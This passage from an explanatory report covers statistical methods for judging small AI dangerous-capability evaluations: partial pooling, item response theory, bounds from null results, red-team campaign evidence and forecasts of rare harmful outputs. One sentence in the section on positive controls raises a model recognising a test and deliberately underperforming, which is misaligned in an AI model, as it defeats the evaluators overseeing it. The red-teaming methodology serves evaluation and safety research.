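| Choice | Estimate for the new task | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| New task only, uniform prior | 29 percent | 9 to 54 percent |
| All 412 cases merged | 44 percent | 40 to 49 percent |
| Partial pooling | 38 percent | 23 to 55 percent |

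### The beta-binomial model

The simplest model for partial pooling of success rates has two levels:

*y ~ Binomial(n, θ)*

*θ ~ Beta(α, β)*

On the first line, *y* is the number of cases the model solves out of *n* on one task, and *θ* is its true success rate there. On the second line, the true rates of all the tasks come from one shared beta distribution. The more the tasks differ, the wider this distribution is. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, again act like extra successes and failures.

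The evaluators can estimate *α* and *β* from the five related tasks:

1. The average score is 45 percent.
2. The variance of the five scores is 0.0137. About 0.0030 of this is sampling error, since each score comes from only 80 cases. The remaining 0.0107 is real variation between tasks, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.
3. For a beta distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, *α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1*. Here that is 0.2475/0.0107 − 1, or about 22.
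4. Dividing 22 in the ratio 45 to 55 gives roughly Beta(10, 12).

Updating this prior with the new task's results again takes only addition:

*Beta(10 + 3 successes, 12 + 9 failures) = Beta(13, 21)*

The mean of this distribution is 13/34, or 38 percent, which is 13 points above the raw score of 25 percent. About 95 percent of its probability lies between 23 and 55 percent. The prior counts as 22 cases and the new data as 12, so the group average gets 65 percent of the weight. For task E, which has 80 cases of its own, the group average would get only 22 percent of the weight, and the estimate would rise from 30 to 33 percent.

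The pooled estimate may need correcting because the evaluators tuned the model's set-up on the related cases. This could have inflated the combined score on those cases by almost four points. If the group average were really 41 percent, the pooled estimate would be about 35 percent.

### Where the extra precision comes from

Partial pooling makes the interval about a quarter narrower than the uniform prior does, without any additional cases of the new task. The gain comes entirely from observing that the related tasks have fairly similar success rates and assuming that the new task belongs to the same group. If the related tasks' true rates had varied by 20 points instead of 10, the prior would have carried only as much weight as about 5 cases, and the estimate would have been 31 percent. If the rates had varied by only 5 points, the prior would have carried as much weight as nearly 100 cases,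 and the estimate would have been 43 percent.

Pooling is justified if the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before seeing the results distinguishes the new task from the related ones. Someone who had read descriptions of all six tasks would have no reason to expect the new one to be the hardest or the easiest. The tasks do not have to be equally difficult, because the statistical model allows for differences between them.

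For a hazardous capability, this assumption is often doubtful. The evaluators in the example chose the new task because it represents the step most likely to stop an attacker, so they have reason to expect it to be hard. The related tasks have plenty of labelled cases because people have studied them for longer, so the AI model has probably seen more material like them in training. Ye and colleagues found that biological models do worse on unfamiliar viruses, which suggests that this exposure affects performance.

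If exchangeability fails, the pooled interval can be narrow and wrong. Suppose an unusual strength lets the model solve 70 percent of problems of the new kind. It would solve about 8 of the 12 on average, and pooling would lower the estimate to about 54 percent. The 95 percent interval would contain the true rate only about half the time. This is a particular concern for evaluators because they are looking for unexpected strengths, and pooling pulls unexpected results toward those on the related tasks. In the twelve-case example, pooling instead raises the probability that the true rate exceeds 50 percent, from 4.6 percent under the uniform prior to 8.1 percent, which could matter to a decision with a strict limit on risk.

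The evaluators can check whether the new result is compatible with the prior. If the true rate came from Beta(10, 12), the model would solve 3 or fewer of 12 problems about 18 percent of the time, so the low score is compatible. Under the same prior, the probability of no successes in 12 on the end-to-end version is 0.4 percent, so the evaluators should not pool that version with these five tasks. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the tasks are similar than failing it is that they differ, because 12 cases would not reveal a moderate difference.

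### Predicting each task from the others

Evaluators can test how well results carry over between five related tasks by predicting each task's result from the average of the other four.

| Task left out | Actual score | Average of the other four | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 percent | 41.25 percent | +18.75 |
| B | 52 percent | 43.25 percent | +8.75 |
| C | 45 percent | 45 percent | 0 |
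| D | 38 percent | 46.75 percent | −8.75 |
| E | 30 percent | 48.75 percent | −18.75 |

The root-mean-square error is about 13 percentage points. Estimating a 45 percent success rate from 12 labelled cases gives a standard error of about 14 points. The other tasks are therefore about as informative as a dozen cases of the task itself, which is useful but not enough to determine whether a rate is above or below 50 percent.

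A better test would copy the evaluators' real situation by hiding all but 12 cases of the task left out. If they combined those 12 with the average of the other four tasks, counted as 22 cases, the typical error would be about 10 points, compared with 14 for the 12 cases alone. Nearly all the improvement would come on tasks B, C and D, because on the two extreme tasks the pull towards the average is mostly in the wrong direction.

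These checks cannot test whether a sixth task belongs with the other five. When the only prediction for each task is the average of the other four, the error is always 1.25 times the task's distance from the overall mean. The checks therefore measure only how much the five tasks vary, which the evaluators already knew. They would be stronger if experts ranked all six tasks by difficulty before seeing any scores. If the ranking predicted the five known results well, the evaluators could add difficulty to the model. They would then need to assume only that the new task does not differ from the others in some other way.

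Five tasks also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between tasks. By the usual formula for normally distributed values, scores like these are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 4 to 33 points. The prior could therefore deserve as much weight as more than a hundred labelled cases, or only about one. Labelling more cases from the same five tasks would barely help, because there would still be too few tasks. A full hierarchical model also puts a distribution on *α* and *β*, so that uncertainty about the group widens the final interval. Beta(10, 12) treats the group as known, which makes the interval of 23 to 55 percent somewhat too narrow.

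Even if all six tasks are exchangeable and have equally many cases, the sixth has a one in three chance of scoring above the highest or below the lowest of the other five. The five scores are an even weaker guide to a task of a new kind. In Irregular's cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the average of the model's scores on the easy and hard challenges would predict a success rate of about 51 percent at the next level up, but the model solved none of those challenges.

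### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Models with several levels are called hierarchical, and AISI staff have built software for applying them to AI tests. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend partial pooling for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are becoming more common because a single attempt at some tasks can cost hundreds of dollars. They also argue against treating a threshold as a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous. If the threshold is 25 percent, a model that scores 24.9 percent is not meaningfully safer than one that scores 25.1 percent, so evaluators should report a range of plausible rates.

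In their first worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put its success rate at 47 percent on coding (95 percent interval 44 to 49) and 84 percent on reasoning (83 to 85), close to the raw scores. The overall success rate would be about 78 percent if averaged over all the questions, because most of them tested reasoning, but the hierarchical estimate was about 66 percent, midway between the two domains. This is a sensible correction when a test contains more questions of one type. The example provides little evidence of how well pooling works with 12 cases, because with thousands of answers the estimate for each domain takes almost nothing from the other.

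Evaluators should think before copying this example's prior on how much domains differ. Luettgau and colleagues assume that the spread between domains is probably below 0.2 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), which is less than five percentage points near a success rate of 50 percent. Coding and reasoning differed far more, but there was enough data to override the prior. With few cases and few tasks, the same prior would pull a new task's estimate much closer to the group than the evidence justified.

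Their rule for declaring two models equivalent, that the narrower of two intervals lies wholly inside the wider one, is also risky on small tests. If evaluators applied it to tasks, the new task would count as equivalent to task D, because its interval under the uniform prior (9 to 54 percent) contains task D's (about 28 to 49 percent). Yet the true rate on the new task could be 10 percent. Its interval is wide because there are so few cases, and failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the two tasks are the same.

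Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use the beta-binomial model to compare AI models across several tasks. In their simulated example, two models take tests of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both answer half the questions on each test correctly, except that model B gets 115 of the 200 right on the smallest test. The simulation sets B's true accuracy slightly higher than A's on that test. A standard resampling method gives an interval of −5.9 to +1.0 points for A's average score minus B's. The interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which model is better. The hierarchical beta-binomial model, which pools data across the tests, gives an interval of −2.1 to −0.3 points and correctly favours B.

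However, the conclusion came mostly from the prior. It carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions for each model and assumed a success rate of 50 percent for A and 52.5 percent for B, which is B's true rate on the small test. With a prior of the same weight that favoured neither model, the interval would run from about −1.0 to +0.7 points and would no longer support the verdict. Longjohn and colleagues openly present the prior as existing knowledge, and using it is right if that knowledge is sound. Still, the example shows that a strong prior can produce a confident conclusion that the test data alone do not support.

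Pooling can also correct for test cases that are too similar. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use a language model to measure how similar the test prompts are in meaning, sort them into clusters, and assume one success rate for each cluster. The method infers the number of clusters from the results. They tested it on four sets of attack prompts, running each test 25 times on two small models of 2.8 billion parameters. Prediction errors were 4 to 73 percent lower than with methods that ignored the clusters. The usual methods had overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, 12 cases would be equivalent to about 2 to 9 independent ones.

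On one set of prompts, the ordinary estimate of one model's success rate was 31 percent, with an interval from 22 to 40. Clustering the prompts with software changed the estimate to 26 percent, with an interval from 24 to 28. When people sorted the prompts instead, the estimate was 20 percent, well outside that narrow interval. The software's clusters predicted held-out results slightly better than the human ones, so it is unclear which estimate is more accurate, but the narrow interval clearly understates the uncertainty. One reason is that the method pools results within each cluster but not between clusters. Its interval therefore doesn't account for how much a new cluster might differ from those already in the test, which is the variation that evaluators of a novel task most need to know about.

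The analysts of the 153-person laboratory trial also pooled results across its tasks, to estimate how much AI had helped the participants.

### Item response theory

Pooling whole tasks ignores differences between the questions inside them. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a question is:

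*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is a position on a scale of ability, not a success rate as in the beta-binomial model. The question's difficulty is *b*, and a model whose ability equals *b* has an even chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 27 percent of the time. If *a* is 3, the figures are 95 and 5 percent. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty beforehand, as the time a human takes, instead of inferring it from the models' answers.

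Easy questions add little to the estimate of a model's ability because, under the formula, a question's contribution is proportional to *p(1 − p)*, where *p* is the model's chance of solving it. This value is 0.25 for a question the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99 percent of the time, so about 25 of the easier questions contribute as much as one of the harder ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this to choose questions suited to each model's level, as some computerised exams do for students, and found this more efficient and less noisy than picking questions at random.

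Such models can greatly reduce the number of questions an evaluation needs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits them to answers from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks, which cover harmful compliance, excessive refusal and truthfulness. It reports that 1 to 3 percent of the more than 5,000 questions were enough to predict a model's performance. Another group collected 65 models' answers to about 110,000 questions and predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks from only 16 well-chosen answers, with an average error below 7 percent.

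Sixteen answers is close to the dozen that the evaluators have, but these methods also draw on many models' answers to large collections of existing benchmark questions. In the twelve-case example, no other model has attempted the new problems, so nobody knows how hard they are. A score of 3 out of 12 could mean that the model is weak or that the problems are difficult. The evaluators could run ten earlier models on the same problems to find out, but experts would then have to grade 120 more answers. The extra grading might be worthwhile if the earlier models' abilities are well known, since it would place the new task on the same scale as the old ones.

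Evidence that item response theory works with very few systems is weak. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares it with simple averages for 8 to 12 systems when some results are missing. Outside language tasks, the paper uses artificial data generated by the theory's two-parameter formula, so those comparisons show how the method performs when its assumptions are true.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that estimates of difficulty and ability also depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks the analysts include. A question that looks hard among general chatbots might look easy among models trained for biology. A single scale of ability can also hide differences between skills. The research institute Ai2, which developed a version with several abilities called BenchMIRT, gives the example of a test that mixes harmful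 requests with innocent ones that look suspicious. Success on the harmful requests mostly reflects safety, while success on the innocent ones is more closely linked to general reasoning. If a hazardous task needs a separate skill, even a precise estimate of general ability may predict performance on it badly.

### Which biology tasks still separate models

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (RAND, August 2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to biology benchmarks to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many of the tasks no longer help distinguish between models, though a set of harder tasks still does. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to bear on real-world risk.

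Overall averages are misleading when recent models all solve most of the tasks in a benchmark. Suppose every recent model solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and a new model raises the success rate on the other 20 from 20 to 60 percent. The overall score rises only from 84 to 92 percent. A reader might conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though the success rate had tripled on the tasks that matter most.

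How closely tasks are related affects which results evaluators should pool. Tasks that every model passes would raise the group average without helping to predict performance on a hard new task. A prior learned from an earlier generation of models may also be out of date, because the newer models have improved most on the difficult tasks. Evaluators can't judge relatedness by subject matter alone. Epoch AI notes that LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, covers everything from interpreting figures to designing laboratory protocols. Only some of those questions would be closely related to any particular dangerous step.

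The RAND findings are good evidence about where models are improving but weaker evidence about danger, because the link between the difficult tasks and real-world risk is theoretical. Gains on these tasks show that a model is getting better at things experts believe matter, which is a reason to run more expensive tests.

### Predicting a costly outcome from public benchmarks

The most expensive tests measure how much a model helps people, and they can take months. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting the results for new models from benchmark scores that developers already publish. They define uplift, *U*, as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and suggest a regression of this form:

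*U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ*

Each *BM* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each *β* is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Analysts would estimate the *β* values from models already tested in human trials. They could then predict the uplift of a new minor version from its benchmark scores. Further trials would be needed only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest different benchmarks for different dangers, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological risk and coding tests for cyberattacks.

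The idea is reasonable for minor versions, which are likely to resemble models that people have already tested, but there is currently very little data to fit the regression to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, of which only five give an uplift ratio. Those five contain nine ratios in total, from 0.94 to 2.5, for tasks as different as planning an attack and reconstructing a virus. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also say, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, that models' benchmark scores are improving but it is unclear whether the models help novices.

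With so few results, a regression can appear to work when it does not. If analysts fitted nine uplift values to four benchmarks unrelated to uplift, the benchmarks would on average appear to explain half of the variation. Only three models have results for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, so with one uplift value per model, two benchmarks and a constant would normally fit them perfectly. The uplift values are also noisy. On that task, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the model a ratio of 2.1, and a later Anthropic system card gave it 1.5.

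Correlated benchmarks cause a further problem. Vaccaro and colleagues note that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general capability, and scores on biology and coding tests probably do too. Suppose every past model had the same score in both subjects, and uplift was 1 plus 0.02 for each point. These results would fit equally well whether uplift depended on biology skill, coding skill or a mixture of the two. Now suppose a new model scores 80 in biology and 50 in coding. The predicted uplift is 2.6 if only biology skill matters and 2.0 if only coding skill does. A regression on the past results can't show which prediction is right, and it is most likely to fail for a model with an unusual mix of skills, such as one trained specially for biology.

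In practice the benchmarks would not be perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation is nearly as bad. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each *β* is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

Analysts could reduce the problem by replacing many benchmarks with one measure of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to place models and benchmarks on a single scale, and Epoch AI uses the method for its capabilities index. A regression with one predictor needs fewer past results, but it cannot distinguish a model with special skill in biology from an equally capable model without it. Using either one measure or many benchmarks works poorly when the newest models have nearly mastered the benchmarks, because a score close to 100 percent cannot rise much further even if uplift increases.

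The ratio they chose as the outcome also becomes infinite when people cannot do a task at all without the model, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, which makes sense for a single trial. But a linear regression cannot include an infinite value, so analysts would have to drop the most worrying results or use a different measure, such as the difference between the two success rates.

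Before relying on such a forecast, analysts should test it by predicting each model's uplift using only the models released before it. Leaving out models at random would make the test too easy, because later models would help predict earlier ones. Analysts should also publish a prediction interval. With nine noisy results from several tasks, the interval would probably be too wide for the forecast to replace a human trial, but the forecast could still help decide which models to test first.

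## What zero successes show, and how rare harmful answers are forecast

In the twelve-case example, the model failed all 12 end-to-end problems, which evaluators call a null result. A model that occasionally solved such problems would often fail all 12 too, so the evaluators need to work out which success rates this result rules out.

### An upper bound from 12 failures

If the model's true success rate is *p*, it fails each problem with probability 1 − *p* and all 12 with probability (1 − *p*)¹². The upper bound is the rate at which 12 failures would have a 5 percent chance:

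*(1 − p)¹² = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22*

The evaluators can say with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 22 percent, because any higher rate would produce 12 failures in 12 attempts less than 5 percent of the time. This bound is one-sided because, with no successes, only the upper limit is in doubt. The upper limit of the two-sided exact interval would be 26 percent.

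Whether 22 percent is reassuring depends on the threat model. It is far below the 50 percent that would worry the evaluators on the ordinary problems, but a model that completes the whole task unaided is more dangerous than one that must be given the steps. Even a 10 percent success rate on the end-to-end version might be alarming, and a model with that rate would still fail all 12 problems 28 percent of the time.

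For longer runs of failures, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Cases, all failures | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
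|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent | 75 percent |
| 12 | 22 percent | 25 percent |
| 59 | 4.95 percent | 5.08 percent |
| 299 | 0.997 percent | 1.003 percent |

The evaluators would need 59 cases with no successes to bring the bound below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. With a single success, they would need 93 cases in total to bring it below 5 percent.

### When failures are not independent

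Multiplying the 12 chances of failure assumes that the results are independent, meaning that for a given true rate, failing one problem doesn't make failing the next more likely. Suppose the problems came from four experiments, three from each, and the model always solved or failed all three together. The 12 failures would then count as only four independent results, and the upper bound would be 53 percent.

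A null result cannot show how strong this dependence is, because 12 failures look the same whether or not the problems are closely related. Evaluators have to estimate it from related tasks or other models. Even weak dependence matters in a large test. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they carry less than a third as much information as the same number of independent prompts. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, rather than putting the equivalent number of independent prompts into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

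Evaluators also have to choose the right unit to count. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision-making system. Their main experiment ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but they based their claim about false alarms on the 20 separate components they had been able to check. None produced a false alarm, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once per set of conditions would have given 54 cases and a bound of 5.4 percent. They reported that figure too but rightly did not rely on it, since results from the same component are likely to be related.

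Kaur found a confusing count in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of prompts that lead to such a response between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the harm rate per response because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

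### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound shows which rates are implausible, but not how much more confident evaluators should be that a model is safe. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Evaluators multiply their earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio. For a test in which *n* prompts produce no harmful answers, it is:

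*likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ*

Here *p₁* is the harm rate of a risky model and *p₀* that of an acceptable one. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent and the test has 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. The risky model would pass 59 percent of the time and the acceptable one 77 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. After a pass, someone who had thought the model equally likely to be risky or acceptable would lower the probability that it is risky only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent.

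Clean results are much more informative about common harms than about rare ones. If a risky model has a harm rate of 1 percent and an acceptable model has a rate of 0.5 percent, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the tested model is risky, and 520 divide them by almost 14. Kaur gives the number of prompts needed at several harm rates, assuming that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of a risky one.

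| Effect of a clean result on the odds | Risky model's harm rate 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If a harm has a 1 percent rate, a clean result on that set could support any of these claims. At 0.1 percent it could support only the weakest, and at 0.01 percent it could support none. Even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds if the harm rate were below about 0.0014 percent. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

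That is good advice, though the figures depend on which two rates evaluators compare. Kaur uses a factor of two because safety reports often claim that a new model halves the harm rate. If the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio for 520 prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77.

Kaur also reports that, at a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the acceptable model at that rate, because a risky model would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable one two or three. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a single harmful answer counts against the model, multiplying the odds that it is risky by 1.54. These comparisons are about how often a model causes harm and do not address whether it is capable of causing harm.

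### Sharp tests need few trials

The same formula gives more encouraging results for tests on which dangerous and harmless models perform very differently. Suppose a dangerous model would solve 20 percent of the end-to-end problems in the twelve-case example and a harmless one 2 percent. If a model failed all twelve, the odds that it is dangerous would fall by a factor of about 11, nearly as much as they do after 520 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 percent.

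Skilled testers who adapt to a model's answers may do better still. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign draws out the harmful behaviour from 90 percent of risky models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is risky by nine (a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9). It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no harmful answers to do the same, if risky models answered harmfully 0.1 percent of the time and acceptable ones 0.05 percent.

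A test can have a high attack success rate and still be uninformative. If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of risky models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, failure is equally likely with both and gives no evidence of which kind the model is. If the rates are 90 and 85 percent, five failed campaigns, even if independent, provide less evidence than one failed campaign with rates of 90 and 10 percent. Evaluators therefore need a procedure's success rate against both kinds of model, but the usual attack success rate covers only one.

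Evaluators must count each campaign, not each prompt, as a trial. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the previous answer, has completed one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different tester or a new random seed and use nothing from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting every question as a trial.

Evaluators can estimate how often a procedure succeeds against a risky model by trying it on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, a test called a positive control. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. A small control leaves a lot of uncertainty about that rate. If a procedure succeeded in 9 of 10 independent campaigns against the reference model, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 61 percent. Suppose the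 procedure succeeds 10 percent of the time against acceptable models. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that a model is risky by nine if the true rate against risky models were 90 percent, but would only roughly halve them if it were 61 percent.

Novel hazards make this harder, because there may be no model known to have the ability. Evaluators could instead give the 12 end-to-end problems to human specialists. If the specialists also solved none, the model's failures would be little evidence of whether it is less capable than they are. If they solved most of the problems, the evaluators would at least know that the test can be passed. Neither kind of control helps if the model being evaluated recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

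### Testing formally for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) uses a statistical test to decide whether a model lacks an ability. The evaluators choose a threshold success rate and conclude that the model is below it only if a model at that rate would be unlikely to succeed as few times as they observed. With no successes, this is the same calculation as the upper bound, but the test also works when the model succeeds occasionally.

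In the twelve-case example, a model at the 50 percent threshold would have a 7 percent chance of solving 3 or fewer of the ordinary problems, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. The evaluators could have cleared the model only if it had solved 2 or fewer. A model with a true rate of 25 percent, half the threshold, would do so only 39 percent of the time, so the test would usually fail to clear it.

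Statisticians call that 39 percent the test's power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Those evaluations could not support the claim that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, though this doesn't mean that the models had them.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which checks the likelihood ratio after every case and stops once it is decisive. Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 10 percent from one of 1 percent, with about a 5 percent chance of error either way. Each failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and each success multiplies them by 10. The evaluators could accept the lower rate after 31 failures in a row, while a test of fixed size would need 61 cases. The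 stopping limits allow for the extra risk of error from repeated checks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential test needs up to 40 percent fewer cases on average when the model lacks the ability.

Testing several abilities at once raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If evaluators test ten abilities at the 5 percent standard, and all ten are at the threshold, that chance is 40 percent when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent between the ten tests, so each must meet a standard of 0.5 percent. Showing that a success rate is below 5 percent would then take 104 cases without a success instead of 59. The Simes correction, which uses all the results together, is less strict but makes more assumptions about how the tests are related.

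Whether evaluators need a correction depends on what they claim. They need one if they publish a list of cleared abilities and want at most a 5 percent chance of any mistake on it. But if they approve a model only when it passes all ten tests, a model that has even one of the abilities can be approved only if it passes the test for that ability. This happens at most 5 percent of the time, so they need no correction.

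### Harmful answers too rare to see in testing

A released model receives far more queries than any evaluation can include. If one query in a million produced a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 queries would produce none 99.9 percent of the time. At the same one-in-a-million rate, a service that handled a billion queries a day would give about a thousand harmful answers each day.

A single answer to each query also reveals little, because a model may answer the same query differently next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. They first took one answer to each request, generated by always taking the most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers with some randomness.

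| Model | Harmful answer on the single try | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent of requests | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

The right-hand column may be too high, because an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would make 63 percent of requests that received only safe answers appear to have produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Still, the results are good evidence that sampling one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful answers.

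### Forecasting the most dangerous query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast harm that has not yet appeared by estimating, for each query in an evaluation, the probability, *p*, that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. Even if every sampled answer was safe, this "elicitation probability" can distinguish a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

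The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*, using natural logarithms. Higher probabilities give higher scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate *S(ψ)*, the share of all queries that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points: *log S(ψ) = aψ + b*.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* should exceed, where *S* = 1/*n*. This gives *ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a*, which converts back to a probability of *exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))*.

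(The formula for *ψ(n)* in Jones and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign in front of *b*, apparently a misprint.)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of *S* becomes nearly linear in the score far enough into the tail, which here consists of the most dangerous queries.

In an invented example, an evaluation has 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has more than a 0.01 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has more than a 0.1 percent chance, so *a* is about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4. If the evaluators took one answer per query, they would probably see nothing harmful. But the line predicts that one query in 100,000 has more than a 2 percent chance. A user who found that query and sent it 50 times would have about a 64 percent chance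 of getting at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer exceeds a chosen level, and the chance that a whole deployment produces at least one harmful answer. That chance can be high even when every query looks fairly safe. If each of 100,000 queries had a 0.003 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be 95 percent.

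The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Most tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. When 900 queries were used to forecast this probability for the most dangerous of 90,000 queries, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

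Across all settings for the most dangerous query, including smaller evaluations, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a typical forecast was useful. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average.

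The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk of the most dangerous query in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. The baseline probably did worse because most queries are harmless, so a curve fitted to all of them is a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. Evaluators still should not be reassured by a method whose forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

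These results come from 2024 Claude models. Another AI model wrote all the queries, and the simulated attackers did not change their approach in response to the answers, as real attackers would. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the method only had to predict the effect of asking more queries of the same kind. In a smaller and more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a key word anywhere in them. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

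### How the forecasts fared in later tests

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the most direct later test, measured how likely each of 85,601 real prompts was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The prompts were messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven open models tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the predicted one. Larger models were no more or less predictable than smaller ones.

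This test was harsher than the original. The forecasts used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the evaluation and hardly represented its extreme end. In Jones and colleagues' tests with 900 queries, the ten highest scores were the top 1 percent. The first word of a reply is also a poor measure of harm. Even so, the forecasts erred in the same dangerous direction for every model, which is a serious reason for caution about forecasts from small evaluations.

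Using a similar score and one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those from 25,000 were too high. Adding a fixed safety margin to every forecast would therefore not work reliably.

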